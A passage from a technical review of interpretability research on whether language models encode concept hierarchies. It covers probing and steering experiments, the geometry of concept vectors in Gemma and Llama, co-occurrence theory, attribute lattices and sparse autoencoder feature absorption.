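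Only some of these links are subsumption. Others are not, since Osaka is part of Japan and Babe Ruth is an instance of a baseball player. Organisms come closest to forming a class hierarchy throughout. The researchers had GPT-5 propose the people and organisations, then checked that each exists in Wikidata, partly because Wikidata has category names that people seldom use. The cleaner names may have made those two domains easier for other language models.

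Scores were highest when W† kept about 150 to 250 of the 3,072 to 5,120 directions in the models' activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, decoding tended to need more directions at levels of the hierarchy where parents have more children.

### Only facts the model already knows

Before these tests, Sakata and colleagues removed every link that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 25,037 of 27,971 places at the lowest level, but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics. An accuracy of about 0.5 on research topics therefore applies to fewer than half of the topics and does not measure how much of the whole graph the model represents.

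The filter makes sense for a study of how models store knowledge. It also means that when LHE picks the wrong parent, the model had usually picked the right one. For example, in Llama 3.1 8B, LHE correctly placed the dolphin under Cetacea but put it under fish instead of mammals, although the model had answered the question correctly. The two tasks aren't equally hard, because the questions offered about five options, while LHE has to choose among all parents at that level. Some facts will also have passed the filter through lucky guesses.

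The filter removes all cases of the opposite kind, in which the model answers wrongly but its activations point to the right parent. Those cases would help in studying divergence because they would distinguish a link the model lacks from one it has but fails to use.

### What a probe has to rule out

A probe can score well by learning the labels, recognising particular words or picking up a property that correlates with the relation, and each possibility needs its own control.

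As a control on the labels, Sakata and colleagues gave every test item a random wrong parent and scored LHE again. Accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to 0.007–0.018. This control is fairly weak, because a probe that usually predicts the true parent will score badly when every label is false. A stricter version shuffles the labels before fitting the probe, which measures how well it can score when there is no relation to find. Fitting the probe to an untrained network, as in the Polar Probe study, tests whether the signal comes from the model's training.

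Researchers use different words for training and testing so that a probe can't score well by memorising them. It is better still to separate whole branches, as in LHE. A flexible probe can learn more from its training examples than a simple one, so a high score from a large network would be harder to interpret. Here the extra flexibility didn't help, and a two-layer neural network reached an accuracy of only 0.34 on Llama 3.1 8B.

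Associations are harder to exclude. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) trained a readout to predict how a model would continue "X is known for", without using the relations they would test. They measured how highly this readout ranked the right answer for each of 28 relations. In Olmo-3-7B, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the performance of affine maps fitted to each relation. A country's capital is easy to decode but a person's father is not, and much of that difference seems to depend on what the model already associates with the name. A probe for "is a bird" should therefore have to beat a readout trained without information about class membership.

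The choice of wrong answers also matters. LHE is given the parent's level and chooses only among the classes at that level, so it is never tested on rejecting "every animal is a bird". Reversed pairs would test whether activations distinguish the two directions of a link. Near misses, such as the non-abelian group S3 for "abelian group", would test whether activations contain the definition or only the topic.

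Steering needs controls too, because any large enough change can disturb a model. Sakata and colleagues repeated their edits with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors succeeded in 0.1 to 1.4% of cases, compared with 35 to 57% for LHE, so the direction matters. Edits meant for one parent also damaged some answers about others. In Llama 3.1 8B, LHE made 21% of previously correct unrelated answers wrong. The support vector machine did about as much damage (19%) but succeeded much less often.

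### Readable but hard to steer

In Qwen3 14B, LHE identifies the parent of an organism 80% of the time, but its edits succeed only 12% of the time. For locations, it identifies the parent 76% of the time and its edits succeed much more often, at 55%. Research topics are hard to steer in all four models. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations Qwen3 14B uses to choose its next word may not be linear. If so, a linear map could identify the parent without finding the representation that produces the answer.

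Part of the gap depends on the prompt. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions. With plain sentences such as "Osaka is part of" instead, average steering success in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.56 to 0.80, while accuracy hardly changed (0.75 to 0.79). The low score for organisms in Qwen3 14B also depended on the prompt. Even the crude vectors made by averaging children's activations steered organisms 54% of the time with plain sentences, compared with 15% with multiple-choice questions.

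The definition of success is also generous, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a related test that kept the higher ancestors unchanged, the new parent became the model's top choice in 31 to 38% of cases, up from about 1% without an edit.

Decoding also transfers across domains better than steering does. A map that Sakata and colleagues trained on one domain often picked the right parents in another, but its edits frequently stopped working. When they used a single map for all domains and levels in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.66 and steering success from 0.56 to 0.36. Using a separate map for each domain recovered most of the loss, and separate maps for each level added little more. The information that identifies a parent therefore seems to be partly shared across places, people and animals, while the directions that change answers are more specific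 to each domain.

Sakata and colleagues also report that the parent vectors form similar overall shapes in all five domains, and that nouns taken from ordinary text form different shapes. But only the parent vectors had been passed through an inverse map and scaled to the same length, so some of the similarity may come from that processing.

The success of an edit depends heavily on the layer. LHE reads the child's activation in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, but edits restricted to layers 12 to 21 succeed only 4% of the time, compared with 40% for layers 1 to 10. A likely explanation is that by the middle layers, the model has already copied most of the information it uses from the child's name to later tokens, so edits at the name come too late, even though the parent can still be read there.

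Training a model to follow instructions widens the gap slightly. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-trained versions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on accuracy and 0.07 to 0.10 lower on steering success than the base models.

### Do edits carry up the hierarchy?

If a model used a hierarchy to reason, changing an item's parent would also change its more distant ancestors where necessary. Sakata and colleagues tested this by editing only the direct parent and then asking the model about every level. For example, after an edit that moves Bukit Panjang from Singapore to the Philippines, the model should still place it in Southeast Asia. An edit that moves Salman Pak from Iraq to Singapore should change its region from Western Asia to Southeast Asia but leave its continent as Asia.

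For Llama 3.1 8B, answers that should have changed after an edit did so 43% of the time on average, and answers that should have stayed the same were correct 86% of the time. The second figure is inflated because many edits do nothing. In 86% of the failed changes, the model's top choice was the same before and after the edit.

Some successful edits also break the hierarchy. In a test of only 28 people, edits that should have changed both a person's narrow and broad class changed the broad class in 71% of cases but the narrow one in only 4%. In most cases, the edited model assigned the new broad class but kept the old narrow one, as if it classified a baseball player as a scientist and not an athlete. Organisations showed the same pattern (78% for the broad class and 17% for the narrow one), but for organisms both classes usually changed (98% and 84%). A reasoner couldn't produce the mixed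 result, because it derives the broad class from the narrow one. The model may instead store the two as partly separate facts, at least for people and organisations.

### Medical classifications

Medical ontologies provide expert labels on a large scale. The most detailed study of this kind, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model's activations from a hospital discharge summary reveal the disease chapter of its main diagnosis. The link between a summary and its chapter is looser than an "is a" link. The study used 8,617 summaries and grouped their main diagnosis codes into the 17 disease chapters of ICD-9, an older version of the International Classification of Diseases. It tested 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

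A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the models. AUC is the probability that a summary from the chapter gets a higher score than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The best single sparse autoencoder feature for each chapter reached 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models.

This is good evidence that models distinguish heart cases from lung cases, but weaker evidence that they place a disease in a class. When the researchers replaced the full summary with a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten best features for its chapter became active in the Qwen models. The features seem to respond mainly to the symptoms, tests and treatments described in the summary. They were also about as accurate in the earliest layers as in later ones, and because the researchers averaged activations over all the words of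 a summary, vocabulary may explain some of the result.

To test steering, Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a direction for each chapter from the features that distinguished its summaries. They added it to the activation just before the model named the chapter, choosing the layer and strength on half of the summaries and reporting results on the other half. The probability of the right answer rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen-family models but by no more than 2 points in the Gemma models, and the confidence interval included zero for two of the Gemma models. In Qwen3-8B-Base, random directions accounted for about a third of the 6.9-point gain. The researchers also tried a wrong chapter's direction, directions built from shuffled labels, and the answer letter's unembedding vector. They used the last to test whether a direction merely promotes a particular output token, and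 it did not reproduce the effect.

In these Qwen models, steering worked best roughly 60 to 85% of the way through the layers, whereas LHE's edits worked best early. The results are compatible because the two studies edited different tokens. LHE edits at the child's name, which later tokens have to draw on, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues edited at the final token, where the model is about to answer. In both studies, the layers where a concept was readable predicted poorly where an edit would work.

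Tests closer to SNOMED CT's own links have used encoders, models that turn a piece of text into a vector. *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (2024) found that every model it tested predicted subsumption better in SNOMED CT than among WordNet's nouns. It attributes this to SNOMED CT's more precise names and better organised hierarchy, so a high score there may partly reflect how the names are worded. *SMI* (2026) used vectors trained on the ICD hierarchy itself, which still recovered it only in part. It reports an F-score of 71.5% for predicting which codes are ancestors of which, compared with 67.1% for the best earlier method.

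A probe can also test for the wrong classification. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) found that drugs cluster better by medical specialty than by mechanism of action in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe based on a pharmacological taxonomy might score poorly on such a model even though its activations are well organised by medical specialty, which doctors also use to classify drugs.

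*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) trained linear probes on the last-token activations of a Llama and a Qwen model to recognise different kinds of failed medical reasoning. Here too, the probes could decode the failures, but adding a fixed vector to the activations did not correct them.

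## Does the geometry of concept vectors mirror the hierarchy?

Researchers fit a probe to labelled examples of the links they hope to find, so part of its success comes from the fitting. To test geometry, they instead compute one vector per concept, predict how a hierarchy would arrange the vectors, and then measure the angles between them. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, the angles come close to the best-known prediction. However, related words tend to occur near each other in text, and this alone can produce much the same angles. The angles are therefore good evidence that word vectors reflect the hierarchy, but weak evidence that a model has a special mechanism for it.

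### A vector that adds "animal" and nothing else

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start from the requirement that adding the vector for "animal" to a model's last activation should make animal words more likely. Adding it should not change how likely bird words are relative to fish words, because a vector that did so would mix "animal" with something more specific.

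This requirement restricts the vector a good deal. Let λ be the last activation and γ(y) the unembedding vector of token y. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). If a researcher adds a vector v to λ, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "owl" and "trout" changes by

v · (γ(owl) − γ(trout))

The ratio stays the same only if v has the same dot product with both words. An ideal animal vector therefore has one dot product with every animal word and another with every other word, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". Park and colleagues choose the origin and the length of the vector ℓ so that

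ℓ_animal · g(y) = ‖ℓ_animal‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 if not

Here g(y) is a rescaled version of the unembedding vector. Raw angles between unembedding vectors have no fixed meaning. Someone could multiply all the unembeddings by an invertible matrix, apply the opposite change to the activations, and get a model with different angles but identical probabilities. To settle on one version, Park and colleagues require perpendicular vectors for concepts that a writer can vary independently, such as the language of a sentence and the sex of its subject. The dot product that meets this requirement is the causal inner product. They estimate it by whitening the vocabulary:

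g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

This subtracts the average unembedding vector, then stretches and shrinks the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction.

The prediction about hierarchies follows quickly if the vector for "bird" is an average of bird words. All bird words are animal words, so each has the dot product ‖ℓ_animal‖² with the animal vector, and so does their average. Subtracting ‖ℓ_animal‖² from both sides gives

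ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0

The difference between a child's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's vector. Park and colleagues prove this without assuming that the vectors are averages. They also prove that the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the bird and fish vectors, and that successive child-parent differences down a branch are perpendicular to each other.

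Suppose the animal vector and the parts that turn "animal" into "bird" and "fish" all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The vectors for bird and fish then have length √2, and the cosine between them is 1/2 because they share the animal part. Unlike a distance, the pattern also depends on which concept is the parent. If a researcher mistakenly treats bird as the parent and animal as the child, the cosine in the test is −0.71 instead of 0.

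A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, forms a polytope, a shape whose corners are the vectors for the values. Three values normally make a triangle and four a tetrahedron. In the ideal case, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the mammal-bird-fish triangle. Moving within the triangle changes which kind of animal the model is likely to name, while moving along the animal vector changes whether it names an animal.

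### Testing the prediction on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets from WordNet. For each synset, they collected the words under it that are single tokens in Gemma 2B's vocabulary, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept only synsets with at least 50 such words. They repeated the noun tests on Llama 3 8B and got largely similar results.

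To estimate a category's vector, they used a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the category's words lie close together and far from other words:

direction of ℓ_w ∝ Cov(g_w)⁺ · mean(g_w)

Here g_w stands for the rescaled vectors of the words in category w, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. The length of ℓ_w is the length of the category's mean projected onto this direction. The words of a category spread out less along this direction than along their plain average, which would be a simpler choice. Because a category can have as few as 50 words in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the researchers also used a statistical correction to make the covariance estimate more stable.

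The researchers first checked whether such vectors exist. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words mostly scored near 1, and random words scored near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored near 0. This suggests that the model's vectors group the words of a category in a way that extends to members that weren't used to estimate the vector.

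They then added the difference between two concept vectors, such as plant and animal, and measured how much the log ratio between pairs of words changed. The table gives the mean change and standard deviation for three examples from Gemma 2B.

| Direction added | Change along that contrast | Contrast one level down | Change along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
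| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the added direction shifts the contrast it should and hardly affects the one below it in the hierarchy. But the effect varies across individual word pairs with a standard deviation of 1.22, so adding the plant-to-animal direction typically changes the odds between a given mammal word and a given reptile word by a factor of about three, sometimes favouring the mammal and sometimes the reptile.

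This test is easier to pass than one that steers a running model. The change equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors, so it is the same in every context, and researchers can compute it without running the model. Park and colleagues also estimated the vectors for this test from all the words, including those they later measured.

### How much of the orthogonality comes for free?

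For each synset, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. But two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02, so the result means little until the researchers show that it could have come out differently.

One control replaced each parent with a random concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. This happens because, if the child and the false parent are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the false parent from the child gives a vector that points partly away from the false parent, with a cosine of −0.71. The control shows that children share a component with their true parents, but not where that component comes from.

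The word lists could explain why the child-minus-parent difference is nearly perpendicular to the parent vector. In a second control, the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which destroys any meaning, and the cosine between the difference and the parent stayed near 0. This happens because every word on the child's list is also on the parent's. Suppose the parent has n words, the child has k of them, and all the word vectors are perpendicular with length 1. If each concept vector is the average of its word vectors, the parent's dot product with itself is 1/n, and its dot product with the child is k/(kn), also 1/n. The difference is therefore exactly perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words are.

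To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each synset, so a child's list was no longer entirely inside its parent's. With shuffled vectors, the cosine fell to around −0.2. Simple arithmetic gives similar values for perpendicular word vectors, about −0.24 for a child half the size of its parent and about −0.16 for a child a quarter of the size. With the model's real vectors, the cosine stayed near 0. The animal words in the parent's sample evidently resemble the missing bird words closely enough to take their place.

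*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that both the orthogonality and the polytopes are trivial consequences of whitening and high dimension. It applied Park and colleagues' code to "nonsense" categories, each made of about 100 unrelated objects, and found similar right angles and polytopes. An untrained, random unembedding matrix also produced them.

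The critique explains this with a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions. Whitening can make six vectors exactly perpendicular, and then any invented hierarchy passes the test. Suppose a, b and c are "bleggs" and the other three letters are "rubes", and the bleggs are divided into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). The vector for blegg is perpendicular to the difference between lant and nant, even though these categories are meaningless. The parent–child relation also requires the blegg vector to be perpendicular to the difference between lant and blegg. This fails when the blegg vector is the sum a + b + c, as the critique writes it, because the dot product is 1 − 3 = −2. The relation holds if the sum is replaced by the average, so the argument still works with this correction. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, too many for all of them to be perpendicular,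 but most pairs can still come close.

The critique also found that words for joy are perpendicular to the vector for sadness, and argues that opposites should point in opposite directions. This objection is weaker, because under Park and colleagues' definition every word outside a category should have a dot product of 0 with that category's vector, and joy words are outside "sadness" just as "table" is. The result does mean that subtracting the sadness vector will not make a text joyful.

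Given these controls, the polytopes are poor evidence that the model learned anything, because almost any three points form a triangle. ChatGPT also generated the word lists for the plots of mammals, birds and fish, which the researchers then inspected, because WordNet divides animals into less familiar groups such as chordates. The test with separate 70% samples is much better evidence, because the shuffled control, which in effect creates nonsense categories, fails it. The critique repeated the plots and the polytopes but not this test.

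The result also depends on the choice of inner product. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma 2B's vectors but did not whiten them, the parent–child cosines were no longer close to 0. The orthogonality may not extend to every subject, since it fails for mathematical concepts.

### Geometry from word counts

If the model's real vectors pass a test that shuffled ones fail, something about their meaning must explain the difference. Park and colleagues derive the geometry from the vectors' function, because concept vectors have to be perpendicular in this way to change one thing at a time. Nava and Wyart derive a similar geometry from how often words occur together, without assuming anything about what the vectors are for.

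They start with the fixed word vectors of word2vec, which learns from the probability P_ij that words i and j occur close together, compared with the probability P_iP_j expected by chance. Their measure of co-occurrence is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

The entry of M for two words is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts and about 0.67 if they appear together twice as often. It always lies between −2 and 2. Earlier work had shown that the vectors word2vec learns are close to the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, and its eigenvalue gives how much the vectors vary along that coordinate.

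The theory's main assumption is that M depends only on the distance between two words in WordNet, and that it is positive and shrinks as the distance grows. Nava and Wyart checked this on English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 places apart. They sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from 0 to 6. The average fell roughly exponentially, close to

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d)

where d is the number of links between the words. This is an average, and individual pairs depart from it. "Bee" and "honey", for example, probably occur together far more often than their positions in WordNet would suggest. The theory treats such departures as noise.

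### The small tree again

The seven-node tree from organism down to fish is small enough to work through by hand. No two words in it are more than four links apart, so the matrix contains only five different numbers.

| Links apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(d) | 1.967 | 0.572 | 0.166 | 0.048 | 0.014 |

To find the pattern that separates birds from fish, give bird the value 1, fish the value −1 and every other word 0. Multiplying by the matrix gives each word a new value, the sum of all the old values weighted by f of the distance. The new values are

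- bird: f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801
- fish: f(2) − f(0) = −1.801
- animal: f(1) − f(1) = 0

Organism, plant, flower and tree also get 0, because each is equally far from bird and fish. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 1.80, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The same calculation for flower and tree also gives 1.80.

The split between plants and animals involves two rows of the tree. Give plant the value a, flower and tree the value b, and animal, bird and fish the same values with a minus sign. Organism gets 0. After multiplication, the new values are

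- plant: [f(0) − f(2)]a + 2[f(1) − f(3)]b = 1.801a + 1.047b
- flower: [f(1) − f(3)]a + [f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)]b = 0.524a + 2.105b

For an eigenvector, these must equal λa and λb, where λ now stands for the eigenvalue. Eliminating a and b leaves a quadratic equation:

λ² − 3.906λ + 3.242 = 0

Its solutions are 2.71 and 1.20. For the larger one, b is about 0.87a, so all the plant words have one sign and all the animal words have the other.

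The remaining three eigenvectors give the same value to all words in the same row. One of them has the largest eigenvalue of all, 3.47, and the same sign on every word. It mostly reflects that all seven words are related to each other.

| Eigenvalue | What the pattern separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | nothing (all words have the same sign) |
| 2.71 | plants from animals |
| 1.80 | flower from tree |
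| 1.80 | bird from fish |
| 1.73 | rows of the tree from each other |
| 1.20 | plants from animals, with the sign reversed between the middle and bottom rows |
| 1.06 | rows of the tree from each other |

Nava and Wyart prove that this order follows from the tree's structure. Swapping the two branches below any node leaves all distances unchanged, so the matrix breaks into separate blocks. One block contains patterns that vary only by row, and each branching point has another block for its split. The block for a tall subtree contains the block for a shorter one as its upper-left corner, which is why 1.801 appears in both calculations above. Adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue, so the main pattern for a split near the root always has an eigenvalue at least as large as the one for a split further down. A word2vec model with few dimensions, which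 keeps only the leading patterns, would therefore separate plants from animals before birds from fish.

Noise mixes patterns more easily when their eigenvalues are close. The plant–animal split's eigenvalue is 0.91 above the next one, so the split should stay recognisable under moderate noise. The two finer splits have equal eigenvalues, so they can mix freely with each other. Their eigenvalue is only 0.07 above that of a pattern that separates the rows, so in real text they could easily mix with that pattern too.

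### From word2vec to Gemma

Because of this mixing, Nava and Wyart compared whole groups of eigenvectors instead of matching them one by one. Their measure is

g(k) = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

U contains the first k eigenvectors computed from real word vectors, V contains the first k from the theory, and the norm sums the squares of all the entries. The score is 1 if the two groups span the same space. For trees of 15 words, a random group would score k/15 on average.

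They sampled up to 5,000 such trees, with two branches at every split, under each of 21 starting words, including "organism" and "cognition". The vectors computed from Wikipedia and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors both matched the theory clearly better than vectors shuffled among the words. The match was also better than in a stricter control, which kept the same 15 vectors in each tree and shuffled only their positions. With smaller trees of seven words, the researchers could test 144 starting words, and for most of them the match was again better than in the stricter control.

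They then ran Park and colleagues' test on vectors built from the fitted formula, again with separate 70% samples for each synset. The cosines between parents and child-minus-parent differences were close to 0, and moved away from 0 when they replaced the parents with random ones. No language model produced these vectors, and they did not have to be useful for steering to fit the formula.

A simple summary of word counts also produces the right angles, so we would expect them whether or not Gemma 2B has dedicated machinery for "is a". This removes the main reason for inferring such machinery from the angles. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful.

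Nava and Wyart computed the theoretical vectors from WordNet distances without noise, so the hierarchy was already in the input and the vectors are not quite a model of raw text. Their evidence that average co-occurrence follows those distances comes from Wikipedia. They reproduced Park and colleagues' orthogonality on these idealised vectors, with more scatter than in Gemma's, rather than on the vectors they computed from actual word counts. Using the actual counts would be a fairer comparison because it would include pairs like "bee" and "honey".

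The theory also covers a favourable part of the vocabulary, because the researchers removed words without a clearly dominant sense and gave each synset a single parent even where WordNet lists several. Park and colleagues also used one parent at a time, so neither study tests concepts with several parents, like those in the ICD-11 Foundation. It isn't obvious what the geometry of such a concept should be.

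### What co-occurrence does not explain away

Gemma 2B's vectors do place unseen members of a category with the rest, and they separate broad groups before narrow ones. Nava and Wyart found the second pattern in Gemma's vectors with and without whitening, so it is more robust than Park and colleagues' right angles. Even if a model learned this geometry from word counts, it could still rely on it to answer questions. Testing this requires intervening inside the model, which neither study did.

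Both studies mainly concern unembedding vectors, which a model uses only at its final step. Whitening the vocabulary does not define angles for earlier layers, and Park and colleagues leave those layers as an open problem. Nava and Wyart tested the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with single-word prompts and found much weaker agreement with their theory. This may only mean that inner layers store the hierarchy in another form, since a concept's parent can still be readable there, as it was with the maps of Linear Hierarchical Encoding.

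A more serious gap is that co-occurrence doesn't explain the direction of the links. Co-occurrence is symmetric, since "owl" occurs near "bird" exactly as often as "bird" occurs near "owl", yet Park and colleagues' test distinguishes parent from child. Much of that asymmetry comes from the word lists, because Park and colleagues built the vector for "animal" from a longer list that includes the birds. The averaging calculation above gives the same asymmetry for meaningless categories. The test therefore shows that the vectors for words fit WordNet's groupings, but not that the model itself represents birds as included in animals rather than the reverse. Showing that would require testing something the model computes for the concept "animal" without using WordNet's list of animals.

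### Concepts as combinations of attributes

A concept's definition usually gives the properties its members share, not a list of members. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) objects that Park and colleagues' vectors leave these properties out, and proposes a geometry built from attributes such as "can fly" and "has feathers".

The proposal uses formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that derives concepts from a table of objects and attributes, like the small one below.

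| | Flies | Has feathers | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
| Salmon | no | no | yes |
| Bat | yes | no | no |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The attributes are all those the objects share, and the objects are all those that have every one of the attributes. For example, the penguin has feathers and lays eggs, and the only animals in this table with both attributes are the owl and the penguin. These two animals and two attributes form a concept, which in this table amounts to "bird". The penguin alone does not form a concept, because the owl has every attribute listed for the penguin.

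The table yields five concepts, and they form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a meet and a join. The meet is the largest concept included in both. The meet of the animals that fly and the animals that lay eggs contains only the owl. The join is the smallest concept that includes both. Birds and fliers share no attribute in this table, so their join contains all four animals, even the salmon, which belongs to neither group.

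Xiong translates this into vectors by giving each attribute m a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. An object with vector v has the attribute if

v · d_m ≥ τ_m

The points that satisfy this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap. Adding an attribute can shrink this region but never enlarge it, so a narrower concept's region lies inside a broader one's, as subsumption requires. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, shifting the origin can set all the thresholds to zero at once.

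Xiong proves that such directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. This theorem provides no evidence about language models, because any table of yes and no answers produces a lattice, even a table computed from random vectors. Evidence would have to come from comparing the lattice from a model's vectors with WordNet to see whether they are similar.

Real vectors rarely fall cleanly on one side of a boundary, so Xiong replaces strict inclusion with a score. Each concept A gets a profile π_A, which lists its average projection onto every attribute direction, scaled so that the whole profile has length 1. The score for "every A is a B" is

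Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) · σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

Both sums run over the attributes. The function φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B, and the logistic function σ turns A's projection into a number between 0 and 1. The score is therefore high when A has the attributes that are strongest in B.

Suppose the attributes are moving, having feathers and laying eggs, and that animal has the profile (1, 0, 0) and bird has (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). "Every bird is an animal" then scores 0.64, and "every animal is a bird" scores 0.58. Unlike a distance, the score can distinguish the two directions of a link. But the gap is small, and the scores have no fixed meaning. "Every animal is an animal" scores only 0.61, less than "every bird is an animal". No statement can score above 0.73, because no entry in a profile can exceed 1. A researcher therefore has to choose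 a cut-off or compare pairs.

Xiong also uses graded versions of meet and join, taking the smaller of the two profile values for each attribute for the meet and the larger for the join. This seems to be the wrong way round. Something that is both a bird and a predator needs all the attributes of both, which the larger values would express. The smaller values keep only the attributes that birds and predators share, which define the join.

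To test the hypothesis, Xiong built five datasets from WordNet, covering animals, plants, food, events and cognition. WordNet does not list attributes, so Xiong had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose a set of attributes for each domain and decide which terms have them. Treating these answers as correct, Xiong measured how well the half-spaces recover which term has which attribute, and whether the result reproduces WordNet's hierarchy. Xiong concludes that models' vectors do encode such lattices.

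The test therefore partly measures whether one language model's vectors match another model's labels. The two models probably learned from similar text, and the test would count a mistake they share as a success. This would happen, for example, if GPT-4o marked whales as having scales and the vectors placed whales with fish. The attributes that SNOMED CT's curators record, such as the site of a disorder, would make a harder test because they don't depend on a language model's output.

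## Do features found without labels correspond to graph concepts?

Probes, concept vectors and attribute lattices all start from a list of concepts, so a researcher who looks for "bird" will usually find some direction for it. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on activations. If one of its features were active only on birds, that would be better evidence that the model has a concept of birds, because nobody supplied the category. Such one-to-one matches seem to be uncommon. Weighted groups of features match graph concepts better than single features do, and the autoencoder's training method can distort the links between general and specific features.

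### How the features arise

For an activation h, the encoder computes a strength for every feature:

z = ReLU(Wh + c)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With ĥ = b + Dz as the decoder's reconstruction, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the strengths of all the features, so it grows as more of them are used, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually fix the feature directions, the columns of D, at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making its directions longer. Some designs have no penalty and keep only the largest entries of z, for example the top 64.

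Training keeps a feature if it helps reconstruct the model's activations with few features active at once. The loss has no term for concepts, and the categories in a curated graph are not always the best ones for this kind of reconstruction.

### Splitting and absorption

One graph node may correspond to several features because of splitting. Suppose a model represents birds with a direction b and adds a perpendicular direction, s for songbirds or r for birds of prey. A small autoencoder might have one feature for b, which leaves out the difference between the two kinds. A larger one can have one feature for b + s and another for b + r, which lets it rebuild either kind exactly with one active feature. But it then has no feature for "bird", so the "bird" node matches only the two features together.

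In absorption, the parent concept still has its own feature, but that feature fails to activate on some examples of the concept. Let a be the direction for animals and o a perpendicular direction that the model adds for owls, both of length 1. The activation is a for an ordinary animal and a + o for an owl. The autoencoder can represent the owl with separate features for a and o, or with one "owl" feature that points along a + o.

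| On a text about an owl | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of "animal" | 1 | 0 |
| Strength of "owl" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | 1.41 |

Both solutions rebuild the activation exactly, but absorption has the lower penalty. It also needs one active feature instead of two, which helps in designs that limit how many can be active. The encoder can easily produce absorption by computing "animal" with the weights a − o, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for owls.

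The "animal" feature then represents animals other than owls, although someone who looked at its strongest examples would probably still name it "animal". The model's activation for the owl still contains the animal direction a, so a probe could find it there. Absorption keeps the error low only because "animal" subsumes "owl", meaning that every owl is an animal. If the owl direction often appeared without the animal direction, the combined feature would add a where it didn't belong, and the error would rise.

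A node may also have no matching feature. Rare concepts contribute little to the total reconstruction error, so training may not produce features for them. Leftover categories, such as the "other" entries in ICD-11's statistical lists, are also unlikely to have one, because their members may have little in common except that they fit nowhere else.

### Finding the feature for a node

The quickest way to match features to nodes is to use the features' descriptions. Neuronpedia, a public website, has short descriptions that a language model wrote after seeing the texts that activate each feature most. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these descriptions with 1,448 concepts in 53 categories from a human-made list. It used 65,000 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and accepted a match when the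 cosine similarity between the concept and the description was above 0.5. A search for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News. The method compares only text, so a misleading description produces a false match even if the feature itself is clear.

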